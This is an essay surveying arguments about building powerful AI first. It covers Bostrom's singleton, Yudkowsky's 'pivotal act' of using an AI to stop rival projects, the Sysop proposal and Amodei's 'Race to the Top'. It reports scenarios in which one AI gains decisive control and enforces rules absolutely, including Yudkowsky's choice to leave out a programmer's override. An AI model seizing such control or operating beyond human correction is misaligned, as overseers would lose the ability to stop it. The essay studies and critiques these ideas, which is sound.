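# Arguments for and against building powerful AI before others can copy it

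## What building first is supposed to achieve

Researchers, and later the heads of AI companies, have argued since the 1990s about whether a careful group should build powerful AI before others can copy it and use the lead to control what follows. Supporters usually believe that somebody will build such AI anyway, so a careful group that stays out leaves it to a careless or hostile one. Opponents reply that rushing would cause the disaster the careful group wanted to prevent, or that nobody has the right to hold the power that success would bring.

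The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a short, early case for building first in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He reasoned that if AI far beyond human ability is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble. Such an AI could help against other dangers, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology, so it would be better to have it before those dangers arise. He concluded that people should build it "with great care, as soon as possible". Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone can build it both carefully and quickly.

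### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Two people can therefore agree about what every existing system can do but disagree about how near AGI is, because they define it differently.

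Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition excludes Deep Blue, a computer that was good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. It could turn a short lead into an enormous one. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sceptical of the idea, describes an extreme version in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, in which China starts with a six-month lead over the United States and gains fusion power and starships overnight. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slower process of the same kind has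 begun. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and those intentions can differ. Bengio and colleagues point out that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system that faithfully serves twelve people is aligned with those twelve. Bostrom listed alignment with only a small group among the risks of superintelligence, along with the risk that a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the system's goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

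### Four ways to copy a leader

Bostrom noted that once someone has built the first artificial mind, each further copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. A rival can rediscover the leader's methods through its own research, or read them where the leader's staff or other researchers have published them, and train an equivalent system. It can also steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and run the model on its own machines. Or it can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

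Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so rivals don't have to build their own equivalents. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system for advanced AI, lists theft, premature release of weights and careless internal permissions as the near-term ways a dangerous capability could spread. Later, other developers could train equivalent models as techniques and computing power become cheaper. A company can guard its files and limit who may query its models, but these measures don't prevent others from developing the same capabilities independently.

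### Prevention, staying ahead, and defence

People who want to build first have at least three different goals, which are easy to confuse because they all begin with building early.

The most ambitious aim of building first is to use the AI to keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, calls this step a "pivotal act". His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems train and run. He does not advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the job would take. The act has to stop every rival, including those who have not yet started, because a single missed project can undo it. Yudkowsky therefore argues that building a harmless but weak system is not enough, since it would not stop a careless competitor who is six months behind.

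Staying ahead differs from prevention in that others will also have powerful AI, but the careful or democratic party will have the better version. OpenAI told a US Senate committee that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over an authoritarian one. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei argued similarly in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The leader must keep working to maintain this kind of lead, because the rival is still working too. The lead could also grow into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough to allow complete world domination, and a leader with that advantage could move from staying ahead to prevention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "race to AGI" only when the winner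 would gain such an advantage. Otherwise, they say, the competition has no finishing line, and the losers may eventually catch up.

The third aim is a head start for defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the systems of those who spend most on computing, and will reach others later as the same performance gets cheaper. In the meantime, the big spenders can use their stronger models to prepare, for example by finding security holes before others' weaker models can exploit them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly argues in *Our principles* (2026) that developers should rapidly use new models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This can work without stopping rivals, as long as the lead lasts about as long as the repairs take.

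Suppose a rival matches the leader's system twelve months after the leader built it. The leader has failed to prevent others from building such a system, but it may still be ahead if it has built something better by then. Defence has still succeeded if hospitals and power companies installed their repairs during the year.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the argument for building first runs like this:

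1. Others will be able to build powerful AI, or to copy it.
2. Whoever builds it first can stop the others or outpace them.
3. Hurrying to be first does not make the first system too dangerous.
4. No agreement among rivals would do the job instead.
5. The first builder may rightly hold the power this gives it.

Therefore a careful group should build powerful AI before anyone else does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct a narrower argument to attack it. Its assumptions are that AGI is technically feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to race. This argument appeals to national self-interest, so it doesn't need premise 5, which is required to argue that the whole world gains when a certain party comes first.

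Premise 1 makes abstaining look pointless and sets a deadline. Yudkowsky holds that even if every powerful actor refrained, this would only delay when weaker ones could build a dangerous system, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin's 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a similar "collective fatalism" within the AI industry, the belief that if the technology can be invented, someone will invent it.

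Supporters of premise 3 often say that researchers learn to align powerful systems by working with them. On that view, slowing down would also slow safety research and would achieve little. Opponents answer that a developer in a hurry, almost by definition, gives up some safety for speed.

Premise 4 usually rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with two developers. If neither races, each gets 3 points; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing scores higher against a rival that holds back (4 against 3) and against a rival that races (2 against 0). So both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. The two philosophers present this as their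 opponents' picture of the world and reject it.

The three aims do not lean on the five premises equally:

| Premise | Prevention | Staying ahead | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Others can build or copy it | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. The first builder can stop or outpace them | Must stop all of them, for good | Must outpace them, again and again | Needs only an interval |
| 3. Hurry is not too dangerous | Needed, for a very powerful system | Needed at every step | Needed, for a system somewhat ahead of the rest |
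| 4. No agreement would do instead | Needed | Needed | Mostly not needed |
| 5. The first builder may hold the power | Needed in full | Needed only in comparison with the rival | Needed only during the interval |

Two of these rows need explanation. An agreement to go slower would remove much of the reason for rushing to prevent or outpace a rival, but it would help defenders by giving them longer to prepare. They would have nothing to prepare for only if the agreement kept the dangerous capability from ever existing. On premise 5, a party that wants to stay ahead for its own benefit need not claim any right. If it claims to be acting for everyone, it has to show that the world is better off with it ahead than with its rival ahead. That is much easier than showing that it has the right to decide for all of humanity who builds what.

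Defence also depends on defenders using the head start faster than attackers can catch up, a condition the list omits. Bengio and colleagues call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance. It can differ between fields, so a head start that is long enough to defend against computer break-ins might be too short for new pathogens.

Some of the premises are also hard to believe together. The argument for building first fails if copying takes a week, because the leader has no time to use its lead, or thirty years, because there is no need to hurry. It works only for speeds somewhere in between. Someone who argues that abstaining is futile because AI spreads easily is also implying that the lead would be short, which weakens the case for building first.

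Premises 2 and 3 are even harder to reconcile, at least where the aim is prevention. Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe by default could stop every other project, so whoever attempts this must run a system capable of killing everyone, and must have aligned it correctly on the first serious try. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by considering when being first would matter. He observes that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in any lasting sense, since every developed country now has both. AI would be different if it improved itself so suddenly that being slightly late meant having nothing. But then its builders would have no chance to debug one level before the next arrived, and he thinks they would be very unlikely to keep it doing what they want. He does allow one other good reason to want a particular winner. If some developers knew how to align AI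 and others did not care to, it would be better for the first group to reach the dangerous point first.

### Who takes which side in late 2026

Yudkowsky, who set out the reasoning for prevention, thinks nobody is on course to carry it out without killing everyone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, speaks for those who put staying ahead first and warn that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China, but in September 2026 he and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind called for slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman says he would rather see many people hold the power of AI than a handful of companies. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future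 (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing even for the likely winner and recommend international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than any of the companies and wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

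## The early transhumanist case for one AI that forestalls the rest

The idea of using one AI to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one developed on the Extropians mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg among the list's most influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, also wrote there. Members discussed the dangers of nanotechnology before those of AI. By nanotechnology they meant molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. AI came into the argument mainly as a remedy for that danger.

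### Gunpowder, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology

Bostrom (1997), in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, opened the discussion on 18 August by asking how to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading. He thought that even early nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life on Earth. He suggested world government as one possible answer and asked whether anybody had a better one. He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon, which he found absurd. He reasoned that one bomb could kill more than a million people and that more than one person in a million would probably use theirs, so everyone would die.

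Sandberg distrusted this line of thought. Fear, he warned, makes people flock to an "obvious solution", especially an authoritarian one. Bostrom answered that people do exaggerate huge disasters but underestimate absolutely enormous ones, and Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, said he was not sure there was much evidence for that. ("Goo" was the list's word for self-copying machines that destroy whatever they touch.)

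Yudkowsky argued that deterrence works between nuclear powers because each could still destroy the other after an attack, but that it would fail if a first strike with nanotechnology were likely enough to succeed. In that case, he argued, the technology should stay with a single group. Bostrom agreed on 26 August, adding only that the group could be democratic.

Another member, Hal Finney, expected a patchwork of stable regions with war zones between them. Bostrom wrote in a second post that day that he had the opposite intuition. Finney seemed to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would not "obtain world dominion", which Bostrom found very dubious. Mark Grant (1997) replied within hours by changing one word of Bostrom's sentence. He imagined someone writing it about the first nuclear power on an Extropians list in 1937, and about the first power with gunpowder on a list in 1337.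 Neither power had conquered the world. Grant argued that a balance of power soon follows as long as several groups can develop a technology.

Grant did allow an exception for a group that might already be strong enough to prevent competing research. Bostrom replied on 27 August that this was one of his main reasons. Another was that a stronger nanopower could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair its own war damage. He insisted that he was predicting what would happen, not saying what would be nicest.

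Yudkowsky (1997) argued that, of the two precedents, gunpowder could not subdue an enemy within days, while nuclear weapons could have, "but we didn't" use them that way. He thought three or four powers with nanotechnology might keep each other in check, much as nuclear states had. But nanotechnology copies itself, so everyone could have it, and he thought a world with more than a hundred holders would be doomed. This is a stronger reply to Grant than Bostrom's, because Grant's balance of power depends on there being few players, and easy copying would create many.

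In September Grant disputed the nuclear history, writing that the United States could not have won a war against Russia even with its early superiority, because the bombs of the time could devastate parts of the big cities but only infantry could capture them. Bostrom had pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both favoured a pre-emptive strike, which never happened. Grant added that some scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave its secrets to the Russians because they saw the danger of a world with only one nuclear power. If he is right about their motive, a leader has to worry about its own staff as well as foreign spies, since some staff may think it wrong for anyone to be that far ahead.

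Damien Sullivan (1997) raised a different difficulty. The labs behind the leader could pool their work, bring more brainpower to the problem than the leader had, and so erase the lead. The easiest way to collaborate would be ordinary public science. Bostrom replied that the leader could collaborate too and would be the more attractive partner. He also argued that slow progress would not protect the others, because at some point a slightly later generation of machines could easily defeat the one before it, and whoever reached that point first would win. Nobody on the list could say whether such a point exists. Bostrom's prediction requires one, and it must give the leader an advantage large enough to matter before the others reach it too.

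The members also disagreed about whether defenders could hold out against an attack. Sandberg thought defence was easier, and sketched cities with sealed compartments and artificial immune systems that would bind hostile machines into inert lumps. In a reply on 28 August, Yudkowsky granted that the two sides might be evenly matched in any single clash, but argued that the attacker would surround the city and have unlimited material. If each clash destroyed one layer on both sides, the city would shrink until it was "the size of an apple core". He admitted that he based this partly on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation in which one stray particle can wreck a large structure. That is weak evidence for such an important claim, though Sandberg had no experiments to cite either.

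### The singleton

The same week, Bostrom described a "Safe Libertarian Future" that anticipates much of what Yudkowsky proposed later. Everyone uploads, moving their minds into a computer. Only a robot can still act in the physical world, and it is wired to do only what a majority of the uploaded people have agreed on. Inside the computer, each person may do anything except mass-murder the others. When D. den Otter, a fellow member who wanted above all to depend on nobody, asked whether people who refused would have to upload or die, Bostrom answered "Yes."

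Bostrom (1998) then looked for a general term for arrangements with one power at the top. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, he defined a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form in the not too distant future. In a post that November, he explained that a singleton could be one mind or contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with efficiency on a global scale. It could adopt many different goals, including letting humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion.

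*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which is the definition most people now use. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would qualify. A moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself might also qualify, if its followers favored one another.

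All of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's first example is an arms race. An arms race is usually a prisoner's dilemma, and every state pays for the weapons even if war never breaks out. A single agency at the top would have no rival to arm against, and it could stop anyone below it from starting a new arms race. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonise space that would waste resources everyone could have shared.

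One of his examples complicates the case for building first. He says a singleton could prevent one state, group or person from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. That winner might itself become a singleton, but he notes that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. His case for a singleton is therefore not necessarily a case for racing to become one, and he warns that creating one by force could be damaging and risky when opponents have significant power.

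Bostrom worried most that a singleton might turn out bad. When a state ruins itself, other states may overtake it or invade it, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that one would form, though by 2005 he said only that this would happen "eventually".

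### A deadline of 2010

While Bostrom mostly made predictions, Yudkowsky wanted to act, and he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) as a set of instructions. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. His goal was to create at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again.

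Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. The dates were his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnological weapons, rather than forecasts of when AI would arrive. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. His estimates, as den Otter quoted them in March 1999, show why he wanted to hurry. His most realistic date for a seed AI was then 2020, but he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. On those figures, humanity would lose if events took their ordinary course, and he put its chance of survival at no more than 30%. Neither the war nor the seed AI came by 2015, so the deadline that justified the haste was wrong. Yudkowsky later turned against haste altogether.

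The plan was open at first. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project to build with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open, as they had developed Linux. Companies would then build an industry on it. He expected the early product to help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, not to replace human experts. The savings would attract more programmers and more computing power. A non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final stage of development.

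After the institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the document was obsolete. The institute planned to have a private research team design the seed AI instead of developing it openly, and the industry might not be necessary. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, though the old plan would remain a fallback if it proved harder. His reason for making the project private was therefore mostly economic, and the note does not mention rivals copying the code. Yet open development would have given everyone the same architecture, which suits a plan to build AI before nanotechnology arrives much better than a plan to build it before other AI projects do.

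### Den Otter's objection and the Sysop

The most thorough dispute about the plan was with den Otter and began in March 1999. People on the list used "Power" for a mind far beyond human intelligence. Den Otter held that any Power other than oneself, whether it began as an AI or as a person, is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict it and everyone is completely at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

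Yudkowsky replied the same day that everyone else could reason the same way. If only one human could ever become a Power, all the candidates would have reason to sabotage each other, and den Otter's own chance could not exceed one in a hundred. He also argued that AI would be ready far earlier than uploading, and that delay would make a war more likely. He concluded that even a selfish person should want somebody to build an AI Power as fast as possible and hope that it was friendly.

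To get around this, den Otter proposed in another post that day that a small group pool its money and brains and upload at the same moment, so that nobody got ahead. Michael Lorrey suggested choosing trustworthy people with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought that would catch only unskilled liars, and that even the most benevolent person might change beyond recognition after becoming a Power. Yudkowsky also distrusted people, himself included, but he concluded that he would trust a mind only if he could see its source code, which human minds don't have.

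A year later, Yudkowsky reopened the argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), proposing a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He argued that if all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same goals, nobody can change that, and uploading a human gives no protection. If they don't, he thought, it should be possible to build a mind that follows its initial instructions for lack of anything better to do. Those instructions would let den Otter upload and improve himself but not harm others. To enforce this, the Sysop would have to remain more intelligent than den Otter. It would also either keep stronger physical defences or, more probably, let him act on the outside world only through an interface it controlled.

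Den Otter replied on 13 March that a superhuman AI is unlike other tools because it has a mind of its own. He worried that it might have a flaw that grew over time, and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He also asked how people would react if a government proposed to implant a chip in everyone that corrected their behaviour whenever they tried to hurt someone. He could not see why more intelligence would make such control acceptable. If uploading and escape into space both failed, he would support a Sysop, but only a temporary one.

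Yudkowsky replied within hours that people rightly reject such a scheme when humans run it, because evolution made humans corruptible. He had considered a programmer's override and decided that the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of leaving it out. He thought the builders would have to get it right the first time, by which he meant producing a design that tolerates flaws rather than a flawless one.

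Yudkowsky then tried to show that den Otter's own plan led to a Sysop. If a thousand people uploaded together and physics gave defenders an absolute advantage, they would all be safe, but he thought history made this very unlikely. If attackers had the advantage, the thousand would fight until one was left. None of them could trust another, or a committee of them, to keep the peace, so they would need a Sysop, which would not be one of them, to stop them from harming each other and divide the resources equally. If they would end up building one anyway, Yudkowsky saw little to gain by waiting, and every delay left more time for a war or a ban on self-improving software.

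Den Otter conceded part of this in his post of 15 March ("In a way yes, for the time being"), but the main issue for him was how intelligent the Sysop should be. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a dumb one, because an AI intelligent enough to be useful would see that it had to improve further. Den Otter also suggested mutual assured destruction in place of a treaty, and later a panel of three to ten Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the redundant computers in an airliner. Yudkowsky saw no gain in the panel because he thought a designer could do anything with one mind that he could do with a group. This overlooks the fact that airliners carry several computers because one may fail, and den Otter feared such a fault in a lone Sysop. But a panel helps only if its members don't share the same fault, and copies of one design probably would.

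### The wager

The argument for the peace treaty is that a guaranteed share is better than a gamble for everything. Suppose a thousand people could each either accept a guaranteed thousandth of the Solar System or fight for all of it, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and nothing if they lost. Yudkowsky observed that nobody can have "a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass".

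If the value of resources rises in proportion to their amount, a guaranteed thousandth of the Solar System and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all of it are both worth 0.001 of the whole, so there is no reason to sign the treaty. If extra resources matter less the more one already has, the treaty is better to some degree. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, the guaranteed share is worth √0.001, or about 0.032, while the gamble is still worth 0.001, so the treaty is about 32 times better.

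But nobody was offering a guaranteed share. The Sysop might fail and kill everyone, so its value has to be multiplied by the chance that it works:

| How a person values resources | A guaranteed thousandth | A one-in-a-thousand chance of everything | Chance of success the Sysop needs to match the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% |
| By the square root | 0.032 | 0.001 | about 3% |
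| Survival is all that counts | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The last row shows how Yudkowsky framed the choice on 14 March. He gave the Sysop at least a 30% chance of working and any one person's upload no more than a 0.1% chance without a Sysop. Den Otter and others had written about individuality and Big Brother, but Yudkowsky thought only the two probabilities mattered, and the Sysop's was higher. A poster called sayke replied that he gave uploading about a 70% chance and the Sysop no more than 0.1%. He said he had made these figures up and asked where Yudkowsky had got his.

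Den Otter asked the same question. Yudkowsky answered that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", while the 0.1% followed from symmetry, since only one of a thousand equal competitors could win. Den Otter accepted the second figure on the large condition that there could be only one winner. sayke thought the uploaded minds might flee, merge or settle into a stalemate. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can outrun a Power, and that if many free minds could live together in peace, the Sysop would see this and release them.

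He then defended a range of 10% to 70% for the Sysop. He argued that going above 70% would mean ignoring how little anyone knew and the puzzling absence of any sign of other civilisations. Going below 10% would require being more than 90% sure that the project would fail, and nobody knew enough for that. According to Yudkowsky's post of 26 March, Den Otter called the range somewhat optimistic but "reasonable enough". Den Otter probably conceded too much. If a Sysop needs four separate things to go right, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of success is about 6%, and reaching that estimate takes no special knowledge.

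Yudkowsky also framed the bet with numbers that no longer clearly favour him. He first asked whether den Otter would prefer a guaranteed one six-billionth of the Solar System or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. Den Otter said he would take the guaranteed share, but that his real rivals were a small financial and technological elite, not all of humanity. Yudkowsky then restated the choice in terms of particles available for computing, keeping his estimate of 0.1% as the upper limit for uploading. AI offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles, and uploading offered a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of 10⁵⁶.

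If value rises in proportion to resources, uploading is always better, since its worst case is 10⁴⁷ particles on average and the best case for AI is 0.7 × 10⁴⁷. Uploading can still be better if value rises only with the square root of resources. At the upper limit of a 0.1% chance of success, it is worth 0.001 × 10²⁸ = 10²⁵, while AI is worth at most about 2 × 10²³. The Sysop would share resources with everybody alive, whereas den Otter would fight only a small elite for them, so at that limit his prize is a billion times larger and his odds are at most 700 times worse. To prefer the Sysop, he must believe that a billion times the resources would make his life less than a few hundred times better. Most people would probably agree, though den Otter thought that only a superintelligence could know.

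By late March he disagreed with Yudkowsky only on questions of fact. He granted that Yudkowsky's approach made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology was easy to build and quickly became uncontrollable, and if strong AI was much easier than upgrading humans. Yudkowsky replied that these conditions held. He added that the members of a group could never upgrade at the same pace, because anyone slightly ahead would keep pulling further ahead. The first person to get far enough would immediately write a Sysop so that nobody else could write one first.

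### Enforcement that nobody can break

Other members accepted that a Sysop might keep the peace but still disliked the idea. Yudkowsky had explained that people would own and control their own computing material, but that an attempt to violate somebody's rights would return an error. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, resented the idea that a Sysop could tell him what he was not allowed to do with a computer his own machines had built. Yudkowsky challenged the critics to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger instead offered a reason to be nervous. To prevent conspiracies, the Sysop would have to out-think any combination of the people it protected, forever.

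In December 2001 Yudkowsky declared the Sysop Scenario "junked" because too many readers insisted on seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours. In another post minutes later, he explained that the scenario had only ever been a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence might choose to do, and that the superintelligence would make that choice. Its motives could be as impartial as a law of physics. He thought the scenario's one remaining use was to show that war between superhuman minds had at least one possible solution.

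Eugen Leitl made the objection in its most general form in June 2002. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", whatever rules the AI enforced and however kindly its makers meant them. Yudkowsky replied on 9 June, first asking whether the laws of physics are evil too. He argued that societies already stop people from shooting each other by threatening them with prison. Blocking the shot itself would work better and cause less fear and pain, and he saw no other moral difference. He made the same argument about slavery, which existing laws suppress only imperfectly. But he called it "entirely evil" for an AI to adjust people's planning so that they never form the forbidden intention. He added that if Leitl had a sound argument, a well-made AI ought to be able to recognise it, since the programmers' opinions would carry no special weight.

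The comparison with physics leaves out part of what troubled Leitl. Unlike with the laws of physics, somebody would choose the Sysop's rules, or at least build the AI that chose them. People can break human laws, and breaking bad ones has helped societies get rid of them. Under perfect enforcement, a mistaken rule would last until the enforcer itself recognized the mistake. Yudkowsky was relying on the AI to do that, so his defence of absolute enforcement depends on his confidence that he could build such an AI.

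Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he asked Leitl for an alternative. Leitl wanted to ban research on AI that could improve itself past human control, and said that how to enforce the ban was a separate question. Yudkowsky called enforcement "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that an attempt to slow progress would hold back universities and non-profits before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Leitl admitted that he had no specific scenario to offer.

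Yudkowsky later generalized this complaint in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which sorts strategies by how many people have to act well. Some fail if a single person or small group defects, and he considered these unworkable. Others need a majority, of voters or countries for instance, which campaigners can sometimes win given decades. A third kind needs only one project with enough talent, money and determination for a particular task. Den Otter's wish to hold back the Singularity until he could upload needs everyone to wait for him. Leitl's ban needs most governments to agree and then control the rest. Building a friendly AI first needs only one competent team, which makes it attractive to anyone who thinks time is short. But such a team could act without anyone's permission, and Leitl had told Yudkowsky that he would not trust anybody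 "who goes on two legs" with that power.

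## The case for a careful company or a democracy to lead

Yudkowsky wanted a single team to build an AI that would determine everyone's future. The people who now run AI companies and shape American technology policy usually argue only that it matters who is ahead when powerful AI arrives. Some want a company that takes safety seriously to be ahead of its rivals, including other American companies. Others want the United States and its allies to be ahead of China.

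Many people, including Amodei, believe both that a careful company should lead and that a democracy should, but the two claims depend on different premises. The argument for a careful company depends mainly on premise 3, that it can hurry without making its system too dangerous. The argument that a democracy should lead because its government answers to voters depends on premise 5, that it may rightly hold the power, though it could still be as careless as anyone.

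### Careful people at the frontier

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made an early form of the company argument in a May 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They wrote up the call and continued the discussion by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn, who was defending Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He thought the institute's work was worth supporting partly because it made it more likely that developers who understood the danger would build AGI, and that a friendly AI would come first.

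Karnofsky also thought it mattered who built AGI first, even if the AGI worked like a map service, calculating how to reach a goal and leaving people to decide whether to follow its answer. He thought such a system could still design superweapons for its owner, and that a week's head start might be enough to build an insurmountable advantage. A reckless person who switched one on first would probably win, but a well-meaning owner who let others check him would be safe. If so, the owner's character matters more than any theory of friendly AI, which is partly why Karnofsky doubted that the institute's research would help.

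He also suggested that a group with real insight into AI should be able to sell something, such as speech recognition or translation. Sales would bring in money and prestige and test whether the group was any good. Tallinn didn't ask the institute to do this, but he called it an obvious tactic for a commercial start-up, and he wanted many more safety-conscious groups, commercial or not. Amodei and others founded one such group, Anthropic, about a decade later.

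Amodei was on the call too, three years before he began working on AI. He spoke only twice and did not argue for building first. When Tallinn compared the task to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that what people thought would defuse it might be the most likely way to set it off.

By November 2026, Amodei was defending a company's place at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on which safeguards builders install, how carefully they train and inspect their models, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since a sizable number of groups can build powerful AI, a company that makes these choices well reduces the risk from its own models. He argues that it can also reduce the risk from other companies' models, because they can adopt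 the safety methods it publishes, rivals have to match its practices to attract good staff, and the public learns about the dangers from its reports. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

Amodei therefore wants a careful company to change how its rivals build AI, not to stop them from building it. His most concrete evidence comes from hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, likes this approach. But he worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice only to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which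 would mislead its rivals.

Amodei admits that a company using this method gains influence by leading, but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to the "top", and that this is not worthwhile if the industry's best safety practices are still far too weak. He also notes Amodei's concession that the method works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. The extra influence from leading would then have to outweigh the extra acceleration. Amodei answers by citing Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. That record is evidence that the company will make sacrifices for its principles, but his larger claim, that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, is much harder to check.

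### Democracies first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence comfortably ahead of China. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon afterwards, and expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also predicted that the American government would end up running the work, much as it ran the Manhattan Project.

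Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace, also proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. Early the next year, in the interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider asked him what such AI would mean for national power. Amodei told him to imagine a country of 10 million people suddenly appearing in the world, each at Nobel Prize level in every field. He said such AI would speed up the economy and science, and probably also help its owner analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

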